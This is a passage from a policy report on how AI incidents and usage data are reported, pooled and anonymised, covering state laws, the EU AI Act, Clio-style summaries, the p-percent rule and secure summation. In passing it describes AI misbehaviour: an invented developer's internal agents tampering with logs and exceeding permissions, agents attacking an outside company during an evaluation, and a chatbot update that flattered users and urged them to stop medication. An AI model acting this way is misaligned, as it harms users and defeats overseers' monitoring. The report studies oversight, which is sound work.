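Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version of the act tied reporting to much greater harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Illinois also uses California's definition, so the company whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft under any of the three laws until somebody was injured.

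Using one definition makes compliance easier, but it could inflate combined totals. A developer that operates in all three states may have to report the same incident to each of them. If each state published only an anonymised total, a reader who added the totals could count that incident three times and couldn't identify the duplicates. The agencies could remove the duplicates only by comparing the companies' reports.

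The European Union's AI Act uses a different list. A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days for most other cases. In California, by contrast, the shortest deadline applies when death or serious injury is imminent.

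Each law covers events that the other does not. If a bank's AI system unlawfully rejected loan applicants because of their ethnicity, that could be a serious incident in Europe, but it would not be a critical safety incident in California. Larkspur's log tampering might be a critical safety incident in California, but it would not be a serious incident in Europe because it led to none of the listed harms.

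European authorities can receive much more detail about each case. The European Commission's draft template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, identifies the product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. The first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and a final report gives the definite root cause. The authority therefore knows which company and product are involved, and can compare a second failure with the first.

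Governments may also pass this information to one another. Arnold and Llerena expect the European AI Office to receive reports that would help American agencies, and the Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. An American regulator could learn about a developer's failure from Europe while the public in both places learned nothing. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to inform the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. They point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face attack because the facts were public.

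### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum runs a separate channel for developers to share information with each other. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI piloted its 2025 agreement. They can share information such as jailbreaks, signs that a particular group is trying to steal or manipulate models, and signs that a model could help with a biological weapon.

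Members share technical specifics, because a company cannot block a jailbreak it has not seen. The agreement allows recipients to use the information only for safety and security, such as improving their threat detection, designing safety tests or creating training data that corrects a known safety weakness.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) wrote that the details of how the agreement worked and how companies used it were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum gave some answers in February 2026 in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had exchanged improved safety protocols as well as jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside the Forum and to build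 channels to governments. The update does not include figures for how many items the companies shared, how often each contributed or how many faults they fixed as a result.

The Forum keeps voluntary sharing between developers separate from reporting to an authority. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that this sharing depends on trust, and that companies would tell each other less if telling another developer about a weakness also created a duty to report it to a regulator.

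That is probably right, but it has drawbacks. If Larkspur belonged to the Forum, it could warn its competitors about the faulty setting, and all of them could check their own within a day, which is faster than any yearly summary. But the state and the companies' customers might never hear about it. Competitors also can't make Larkspur repair the monitor, and they have no duty to tell anyone if it doesn't.

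### Many reports about one system

Combined reports can still name the company. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports from many people about a single named AI system. Anyone the system affects can report a problem they have experienced. An administrator combines the reports over time to find patterns, then acts if a pattern is serious enough.

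The paper's main model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which collects reports of health problems after vaccination. One person's illness after a vaccine proves little, since people also fall ill by chance, so analysts look for problems that appear unusually often with a particular vaccine. During the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors first noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of the combined reports suggested that the higher risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that investigators could have confirmed this sooner if they had separated the reports by demographic group from the start.

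The same approach could work for a chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suspect that Twitter helped by crudely adding up complaints, because likes and reposts showed how many people had the same problem. A fault that affected fewer people, or made for less entertaining posts, could easily have gone unnoticed.

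Suppose 400 people report that Larkspur's chatbot told them to stop taking a prescribed medicine, while four other developers' chatbots attract 30 such reports each. An administrator who combines the reports about each system can publish "400 people reported this about Larkspur's chatbot", so doctors can warn their patients and Larkspur knows what to fix. An agency that combines the reports across companies can say only that there were 520 reports about five chatbots, which would also be true if each company had received 104. Both methods keep individual users anonymous, but combining reports across companies also keeps the developer anonymous.

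Larkspur's chatbot may have 400 reports because it has far more users, so the total doesn't prove that it is worse. Showing that would require comparing the number of reports with exposure, the amount the chatbot is used. People also differ in how likely they are to complain. Dai and colleagues suggest either allowing for a range of reporting rates in the analysis or checking a sample of the reports.

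Who runs the scheme also affects how reports are investigated and acted on. A developer can investigate complaints about its own product in detail and fix the faults, but it can also ignore the complaints. A hospital that collects its doctors' complaints about an AI note-taking tool cannot rewrite the software, but it can tell doctors which errors to watch for and press the supplier to correct them. A government agency or charity usually knows only what the reports contain, though it can apply legal or public pressure.

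Even when reports include names, someone has to look for patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint in its database to the financial company concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from analysing them together.

Dai and colleagues also know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Such a scheme would suit faults that users can see, such as bad medical advice. It would be of little use for Larkspur's log tampering, because no customer was present when it happened. To learn about failures inside a developer, an overseer still needs the company's own reports, an employee who speaks up or an auditor with access.

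### What counts as one incident

Before an agency can publish a total, it has to decide what counts as a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, which includes whether repeats of the same failure should count separately and how to count harm spread across many people or many deployments of one model.

About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack over roughly two and a half days. California's attorney general called it "only one of 80 known incidents", which treats the whole attack as a single incident. Another developer might log one incident per agent, or about 700. If an agency added the two developers' figures, most of the total would reflect how the second developer counts incidents.

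Larkspur's case is smaller but has the same problem. Counting by cause gives one incident, the changed setting, while counting by attempt gives three. If an agency counts causes, a company that leaves a fault unrepaired for a year looks no worse than one that repairs it overnight. If it counts attempts, it penalises companies that search their logs thoroughly. A summary could give both numbers, as long as every developer used the same rules.

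The reporting process can also affect the count. If Larkspur found a fourth attempt in May, it could amend its April report or file a new one. The office would then have either one report or two, even though the agents had done the same thing.

Whether harms are reportable can depend on whether they are counted as one incident or several. The July 2025 version of SB 53 defined catastrophic risk as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose the same model caused 40 serious injuries in each of three cities. The 120 injuries would exceed the threshold if they were counted as one course of conduct, but not if each city were counted as a separate incident.

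Incidents are also hard to categorise, because an agency can sort them by cause or by harm and readers need different counts. A regulator that wants to prevent failures needs to know how many incidents began with a faulty setting, while a hospital wants to know how many injured patients. SB 53's categories overlap, since a loss of control that killed 60 people could count both as a loss of control and as a catastrophic risk that had materialised. If the office listed it under both, the category totals would add up to more than the number of incidents.

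Changing the categories makes it harder to compare years, but keeping them fixed can make them useless. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification based on the AI methods in use before transformers (the design behind today's language models), which would now put most incidents under "other". An agency can partly solve this by keeping the original descriptions and re-sorting old reports whenever it changes the categories, though readers who have only the published totals can't do the same.

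Near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, are the events most likely to be missing from incident reports. The European definition excludes them, and California's covers them only under its deception clause. Some public databases include them, among them the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported failures. But that database relies on news stories and submissions from the public, and a near miss inside a company usually produces neither.

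Developers can also overlook near misses, such as failed tampering attempts. In a study of failures in generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Customers complain when a service stops working, which can alert the company to a failure its monitors missed, but they don't complain about a failed tampering attempt. Other dangerous industries routinely collect near misses as part of safety monitoring, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

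The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses should mostly be reported voluntarily, because a broad legal duty to report would produce so many reports that regulators could overlook the serious ones. That duty would apply to the Forum's own members. Sidhu and colleagues cite other researchers who want developers to report every incident and near miss, partly because events that seem trivial individually may together reveal a serious problem.

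A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring a brief notice soon after the most serious events and a periodic list of the rest. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar, with longer deadlines for less urgent incidents and the option for companies to anonymise and combine their reports. Anonymity may make companies more willing to admit near misses, but if Larkspur's monitor failed again the following year, the regulator could not tell whether both reports came from the same company.

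## How usage data is collected and summarised

Incident reports leave out all the times a system worked properly. Developers have a record of that ordinary use in their users' conversations. They cannot simply publish these conversations, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and families, so developers publish totals instead.

These totals protect users' identities. For example, the sentence "0.1% of Larkspur's users asked about debt" identifies Larkspur but none of its users. The combined totals that California will publish under SB 53 also protect developers' identities.

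### From conversation to statistic

Anthropic has documented its own system in detail. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how AI models can read and sort conversations so that staff don't have to. Suppose a nurse asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help with a complaint about unpaid overtime and names the clinic. Clio would process the conversation like this:

1. A small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions forbid names, places and other proper nouns, so the answer might be "The user asked for help writing a complaint about unpaid overtime." Ordinary software records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
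2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into groups. It puts each list in the group with the nearest centre, recalculates the centres and repeats.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. It checks both because one person could have hundreds of conversations about the same clinic.
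4. A larger model reads 50 summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description of what sets the group apart. Its instructions also forbid private information.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio sorts the remaining groups, of which there may be thousands, into broader categories. The nurse's conversation might end up in "Write workplace complaints", within a category for professional writing.

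Clio also treats details that could identify a small organisation as private, so the clinic's name should not appear in its summaries. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio would cost $48.81.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final check. A few authorised staff can then trace a group back to particular accounts, which is how Anthropic found and banned a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. Readers of its reports cannot investigate a worrying total in this way.

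### Accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about 18 harmful topics, partly because Claude was evasive about such material. Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations covering several topics.

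To test privacy, the researchers had a model score how easily the data at each stage could identify someone. About 10% of 5,000 raw conversations contained private information. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and the model found none in the final group descriptions. The scoring model could make mistakes, though it classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and published the results of an outside privacy audit. Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from data that Anthropic was about to release. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that they failed, but that they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group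 sizes substantially in future studies.

Neither test provides a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes attacks that made a local copy of Clio reveal the medical history in up to 65% of the invented patient chats they targeted. Anthropic thinks outsiders could manipulate its real system, but that doing so would be impractical.

The main alternative is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. Clio's designers thought this would be hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. *Urania* (2025) applies it to summaries of conversations, in part by publishing only keywords that several conversations share. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) first calculates protected statistics, then uses a language model only to put them into words.

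### Letting outsiders ask the questions

A developer that analyses its own data also chooses which questions to ask about it. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR write their own questions, which Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations per group. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic could review their work for privacy problems, its own confidential information, inaccuracies, and anything that could help people break its usage rules. It altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study and left in most of those that described misuse.

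The results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a fault even where there was none, and they cannot read the conversation to check. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but its users are more casual than Claude's, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had distorted them.

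Anthropic advises against using the sizes of Clio's groups to measure how common a harm is. Clio's instructions encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly, so minor problems can sound serious, and two runs on the same conversations produce different groups. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead. It also warns that the 2024 accuracy tests covered only the topics of conversations. They did not test Claude's judgements of users' emotions or of its own behaviour, which an overseer would often care about most.

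### Which reports cover which companies

The latest usage reports from Anthropic and OpenAI each give totals for one company. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts conversations with Claude. Earlier editions each used a seven-day sample, but Anthropic now samples every day and can follow changes by the hour. Personal conversations rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. In November, Anthropic also published a study of 207,049 sessions about research. Data analysis was the purpose of 33.7% of the Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

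OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated on 26 October, counts messages instead. It covers ChatGPT accounts that individuals manage and leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI notes that the data therefore probably understates business and technical use.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million conversations, covers several developers. It comes from a website where visitors could try different companies' models, and it names the model in each conversation, so readers can identify the developer. However, it doesn't show how the developers' ordinary customers behave. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on it, they found more attempts to test models' limits than among Claude's users.

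### OpenAI's mental health estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI published unusually sensitive figures about its own users. It had written detailed guides to the signs of a mental health emergency, consulted clinicians about them, and estimated how often those signs appeared in ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

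| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A rate of 0.07% means 70,000 people per 100 million weekly users. The three rows can't be added together because one person may show several signs. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

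OpenAI describes these estimates as initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot. A detection system that catches most of them will also flag some harmless ones, and OpenAI's announcement does not include the system's error rates. OpenAI also says future figures may not be comparable with these, so even a fall in its own rate might reflect a new method.

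### Why rates from two companies do not add up

Two companies' rates can be combined only if both companies measure the same thing, and whoever combines them must weight each company by its size. If Fenwick, another invented developer, reported that 0.1% of its conversations show signs of suicidal thoughts, adding that to OpenAI's 0.15% would give a meaningless number.

Developers may count in different units. For example, 100 users might each have two conversations and send ten messages in each. If one user sends two worrying messages in a single conversation, the rate is 1% of users, 0.5% of conversations or 0.1% of messages. The percentage of users also depends on the period measured, since more users will have had at least one such conversation over a year than over a week.

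Companies' detection systems also make different mistakes. Suppose 700 in every million users at each of two companies show signs of psychosis or mania, and each company's system catches 630 of them. The first system wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users, or about 1,000 people per million. The second wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, or about 100. Unless the companies correct for these errors, the first will report a rate of 0.16% and the second 0.07%, although the true rate is the same at both.

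Two systems at the same company can also give different results. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a model that scored conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Across groups of conversations, the correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. The classifiers often flagged harmless statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and missed translations of sexually explicit text. The reported rate also depends on the threshold a company chooses. A company that counts every score of 3 or more as concerning will report a higher rate than one that counts only 5s.

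Companies also have different kinds of users. A company that sells mostly to businesses will probably see fewer conversations about loneliness than one that sells mostly to individuals, regardless of which chatbot is safer. Some people use both companies' products, so adding the numbers of affected users could count them twice.

A pooled auditor could avoid many of these problems by giving every developer the same questions, threshold, units and dates, and by testing each detection system on the same labelled examples. Anthropic's pilot shows that a developer can use private conversations to answer outsiders' questions. The companies' customers would still differ, but the auditor could report results separately for similar groups, such as adults on personal accounts.

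### Counting incidents against use

Comparing the safety of two products requires dividing each company's incident total by exposure, or amount of use, even when both companies count incidents in the same way. For example, 400 people reported that Larkspur's chatbot told them to stop taking a prescribed medicine. If 30 people reported the same about Fenwick's in the same month, those totals alone would not show which chatbot was safer.

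| | Larkspur | Fenwick |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 400 | 30 |
| Conversations | 200 million | 5 million |
| Users | 20 million | 2 million |
| Reports per million conversations | 2 | 6 |
| Reports per million users | 20 | 15 |

Larkspur has more than 13 times as many reports, but a conversation with its chatbot is only a third as likely to lead to one. Its rate per user is higher, though, because its users have four times as many conversations each. Someone about to ask one question would want the rate per conversation, while a health agency might care more about the share of users affected.

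Conversations about medicine would be a better measure of exposure than either, since a chatbot is unlikely to give dangerous medical advice in conversations about other subjects. A system like Clio can estimate how many there are. But if a developer reports only the share of its conversations that are about medicine, an overseer can't calculate a rate without also knowing the total number of conversations, which the developer may want to keep from competitors.

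Customers' conversations are also the wrong measure for failures inside a company. To compare how often internal agents tamper with logs, an overseer would need to know how many hours the agents worked or how many tasks they attempted.

### California's crisis-referral reports

California will soon collect counts from several companies without asking how much their products are used. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. From 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually how many times it referred users to crisis services, such as a suicide hotline, in the previous calendar year. It must also describe its procedures for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post data from them online.

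The 2025 text forbids personal information about users but does not say whether the office should name the operators. The office must post "data from a report", which suggests separate figures for each company, but the reports may include "only the information listed", and the operator's name is not on the list. Operators must also publish on their websites details of their procedures for preventing suicide and self-harm content, so readers may be able to identify a company if the office posts its procedures next to its count. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed an amending law, SB 1119, which replaces the rules on minors with broader child safety requirements, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

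The number of users is not on the list either, so no one can calculate a rate from the reports alone. A high count could mean that a chatbot has many users, that more of them are in distress, or that its operator is good at noticing distress. Suppose 1,000 people mention suicide to each of two chatbots, and the first refers 900 of them to a hotline while the second refers 200. Anyone who treats referrals as a measure of harm will conclude that the first chatbot is more dangerous, even though its operator is more careful.

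## How a developer's identity is hidden and when it can be released

A statistical agency can usually hide any one shop in a total that covers thousands, but frontier developers are much harder to hide because there are so few. Four companies took part in METR's 2026 exercise and their names are public, so a random guess at which one was behind an anonymous finding would be right a quarter of the time.

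### Clues that give a company away

Suppose the public knows which five developers took part in a pooled audit. The report says that Developer C let its monitoring lapse. Other chapters mention that Developer C sells a coding agent, released a model in February and has more than 10 million users. Three of the five sell coding agents, two of those released a model in February, and only one of those two, Larkspur, has that many users. Readers can therefore identify Developer C as Larkspur by combining the three facts, even though no single one is enough.

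Some events are so distinctive that one sentence is enough to identify the developer. If people who follow the industry read in a summary that "agents at one developer attacked an outside company during an evaluation", most would think of OpenAI and Hugging Face, even without a date. Kolt and colleagues warn that the evaluations a developer runs can also reveal its identity. If only one company in the group makes a model for designing proteins, a finding about protein-design tests must be about that company.

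Competitors can work out more than the public because they know their own figures. Suppose a report includes the sentence "At two of the five developers, monitoring of internal agents lapsed for more than a week." To an outsider, each developer has a two in five chance of being one of the two. Fenwick, one of the five, knows that its monitoring never lapsed, so it can
 raise the chance for each of the other four to one in two. A finding about "all five developers" applies to every one of them, so it doesn't hide which developers are involved.

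sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide for agencies that publish business statistics, therefore assumes that the person trying to identify a company is a competitor or somebody else who knows the industry well. One of its examples is a financial adviser who works for three of the four companies behind a total and can subtract their figures to get the fourth. A cloud supplier or investor with ties to several AI developers could do the same.

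Readers can also work out a developer's figures by subtraction. If a joint report gives 100 incidents at five developers, and a corrected edition gives 40 at four, the developer that left had 60. Withholding a sensitive number may not help if the total and the other numbers are published. If an agency reports 12 incidents, of which 7 involved deception and 4 involved loss of control, and withholds the number that involved model theft, readers can work out that the missing number is 1. Agencies deal with this by withholding a second number. If the agency also withheld the 4, readers would know only that the two missing numbers add up to 5.

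*Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that somebody who knows the rules for publishing totals could file carefully crafted reports, then use the published figures to learn about a competitor's incident. For example, if an agency publishes a category only once it contains five reports, Fenwick could file four trivial ones. If the category then appears with a count of five, Fenwick knows that exactly one report came from somebody else, and it may be able to guess who. The agency could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of companies instead of reports.

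The same paper recommends that standard reports replace free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain a reasonable number of reports. This is difficult with five developers. A category such as "monitoring failure" might cover several of them, but readers could not tell from it whether to look for a changed setting or a stolen password.

### The p-percent rule

The simplest test of whether a total is safe to publish is to count the contributors. Agencies usually require at least three, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly. But this test doesn't account for the contributors' sizes. If one company supplies 99% of a total, the total is almost the same as that company's figure, however many small companies also contribute.

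The p-percent rule takes size into account. A total is unsafe if what remains after removing the two largest contributions is less than p% of the largest. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

The rule removes two contributions because the second-largest contributor can make the best estimate of the largest. For example, four developers might report how often their internal agents exceeded their permissions in a year. Larkspur reports 60 cases, Fenwick 25, Harrow 10 and Osier 5, for a total of 100. Fenwick subtracts its own 25 and knows that Larkspur had at most 75. That estimate is 15 cases, or 25%, above Larkspur's true figure because it includes Harrow's and Osier's cases.

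If the agency sets p at 20, the remainder must be at least 12, which is 20% of 60. The remainder is 15, so the agency can publish the total. If the agency sets p at 30, the remainder must be at least 18, so the agency has to withhold the total or combine it with something else. By choosing p, the agency limits how accurately one company can estimate another's figure.

The basic rule assumes that companies don't share their figures and that Fenwick knows nothing about the smaller companies' counts. If Fenwick and Harrow combined their figures, they could subtract 35 from 100 and estimate Larkspur's count at 65, about 8% too high. If Fenwick could already guess the smaller companies' combined count to within 50%, its estimate for Larkspur would be off by at most 7.5, or 12.5%, so the total would be unsafe at p = 20. Stricter versions of the rule cover both cases, but the agency has to guess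 which companies might cooperate and what they already know.

sdcTools insists that agencies keep the value of p secret. If Fenwick knew that p was 20 and saw the total published, it could infer that the remainder was at least 20% of Larkspur's count. Larkspur's count could then be no more than 75 ÷ 1.2, or 62.5, which is very close to 60. But if p is secret, the public can't check whether an agency that withholds a total really had to.

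A large company can make a total publishable by accepting the risk that others will estimate its count. If Larkspur gave permission, the agency would need to protect only the other three companies. Fenwick has the largest count of the three, and Larkspur is best placed to estimate it. Subtracting both companies' counts from the total leaves 15, twice the 7.5 (30% of Fenwick's 25) that the rule requires at p = 30. A developer with an unusually high count has little reason to volunteer, though an overseer could make this permission a condition of joining.

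The agency must also treat subsidiaries of one company as a single contributor. Otherwise a developer that reports separately for its research laboratory and its cloud business could make a total look safer to publish than it is.

### Antitrust limits on sharing data

Competition law is another reason to disguise individual companies' figures. Companies that know each other's prices, costs and plans can avoid competing without discussing it, and a joint report could give them that information.

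US agencies used to offer a safe harbour for surveys of competitors. It came from a 1996 policy statement on health care, and WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) lists its conditions:

- A third party managed the survey.
- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five companies contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it.
- Nobody who received the results could identify the source of any particular information.

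The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the framework to other industries in 2014. The framework's third condition is much stricter than the p-percent rule at any usual setting. If no company contributes more than 25%, the two largest contribute at most half, so the remainder is at least twice the largest contribution. The invented total of 100 would fail because it has only four contributors and one of them accounts for 60%. METR's exercise would also have had too few companies. A three-month delay would make a warning about a current fault almost useless.

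The Justice Department withdrew the safe harbour in February 2023. A senior official, Doha Mekki, had explained why the day before, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges*. Mekki argued that an exchange run by a third party can harm competition as much as a direct one, and that algorithms have made old data more valuable. Having five participants also offers little protection if together they hold a large share of the market, as the leading AI developers do. The FTC later withdrew its own version, which left the agencies' current policy unclear, according to JD Supra's *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies*.

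The Justice Department and the FTC have not yet replaced it. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance, including on data sharing.

AI companies have since asked for more certainty about working together on safety, but officials doubt they need an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law can accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law.

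Under that approach, companies could probably share incident reports and model vulnerabilities, but sharing release dates, training budgets or plans to slow development would be riskier. A pooled auditor could therefore publish the number of monitoring lapses with little risk, but it should be much more careful with evidence of how fast each company is building its next model. Even favourable guidance would not stop private lawsuits, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing protections from Congress cover pacing agreements only in part. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether coordinated slowdowns need special protection.

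Using an intermediary may not prevent competition-law problems if the information is commercially sensitive. Two US appeals courts recently considered software that recommends prices to competing businesses, and according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the question in both cases was whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. The European Commission can act against an exchange of information without showing that the companies made a formal agreement. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are less strict about genuinely aggregated data, in which one company's figures are hard to recognise.

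### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

An intermediary that sees every company's figures can leak them, lose them to hackers or receive a court order for them. Secret sharing, one of the techniques behind secure multiparty computation, avoids these risks by letting companies calculate a total without showing anyone their own figures.

Larkspur, Fenwick and Harrow want to know their total number of monitoring lapses. They had 7, 4 and 2, respectively. They keep only the last two digits of every sum, so 207 becomes 07.

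1. Each company splits its count into three pieces between 0 and 99. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that the pieces add up to its count.
2. Each company keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each company adds up the three pieces it now holds and announces the result.
4. Anyone can add the three announced numbers to get the total.

| | Piece held by Larkspur | Piece held by Fenwick | Piece held by Harrow | Last two digits of the sum |
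|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur's count | 52 | 81 | 74 | 07 |
| Fenwick's count | 19 | 60 | 25 | 04 |
| Harrow's count | 88 | 33 | 81 | 02 |
| Announced | 59 | 74 | 80 | 13 |

Fenwick learns nothing from the 81 it receives from Larkspur, since Larkspur could have sent 81 whether it had 7 lapses or 70. The method works for any total up to 99, and the companies can use more digits for larger figures. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) applied a secure-sum protocol to financial data in billions of dollars, with each input between 0 and 10,000.

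The total can still reveal a company's figure. Fenwick can subtract its own 4 from the total of 13 and learn that Larkspur and Harrow had 9 between them. If Fenwick and Harrow share their figures, they can work out that Larkspur had 7. Encryption cannot prevent this, because the calculation uses only the companies' own figures and the published total.

Secret sharing also makes the p-percent rule harder to apply, because checking it requires the two largest contributions, which secret sharing hides. The companies could run the check inside the encrypted calculation, but comparing hidden numbers takes a more complicated protocol than adding them.

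### MIT's test with real companies

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have used encrypted calculation to study losses from cyberattacks. Seven large companies, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, contributed data on 50 security incidents. The researchers wanted to know which of nearly 200 standard precautions would have prevented the most expensive incidents.

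Their platform, SCRAM, uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, each company then used its own secret key to help decrypt the result, but not the underlying data. Without telling competitors about their own attacks, the companies learned which three kinds of failure had the largest total losses, each more than $1 million: failures to stop malicious software, communication through unauthorised ports (network connections that should have been closed), and poor management of activity logs.

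SCRAM was still a fairly simple prototype. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that it could only count and add, relied on a central body to combine the keys and data, and required people to enter data by hand on computers disconnected from any network.

SCRAM's published totals also exposed sensitive information about individual participants. Magrefty's 2024 thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, showed this by treating the totals as a set of equations and inequalities and solving them. SCRAM had protected the data during the calculation but had not limited what the results could reveal.

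The researchers hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, which they thought would be enough to estimate the dollar cost of each kind of failure. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) reports that a later study of local governments' defences used data from 84 organisations. Overseers of frontier AI can't assemble a pool that large, because there are fewer than 80 frontier developers.

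### Secrecy does not make the inputs true

If Larkspur enters 0 instead of 7, the three companies will get a false total of 6 even if they add the figures correctly. *Reduce to the Max* (2011) describes a method for privately adding up data such as security incidents. It assumes that participants may try to discover each other's figures but will not supply incorrect ones, which is optimistic for a developer with something to hide.

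Honest mistakes are also harder to catch. One company in the SCRAM exercise formatted its data wrongly, which affected the quality of the analysis. All seven companies said they blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through those ports caused many of the expensive losses. Some of the blocks may have been incomplete, or attackers may have got through blocks that were working properly. Researchers who see only encrypted answers cannot check which happened, though an auditor with access to each company's network could.

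An auditor could inspect each developer's records and digitally sign the developer's figure before the calculation. The other developers would still learn only the total, but they would know that an auditor had checked each figure. This brings back an intermediary who knows the figures, although each developer could use a different auditor so that no auditor knew them all.

Kolt and colleagues suggest legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors to help detect it. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. But these measures can deter false reporting only if someone is able to detect it.

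### Adding noise

Differential privacy can protect whole companies as well as individual users, and it works no matter how much the reader already knows. The intermediary adds a random number to the true total. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the amount of randomness, and a smaller epsilon gives more privacy.

The exact definition compares two calculations of the figure, one with Larkspur's data and one without. For any set of possible results, the probability of getting a result in that set may differ between the two calculations by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.72 times as likely with Larkspur's data as without it, so the result gives only weak evidence about Larkspur.

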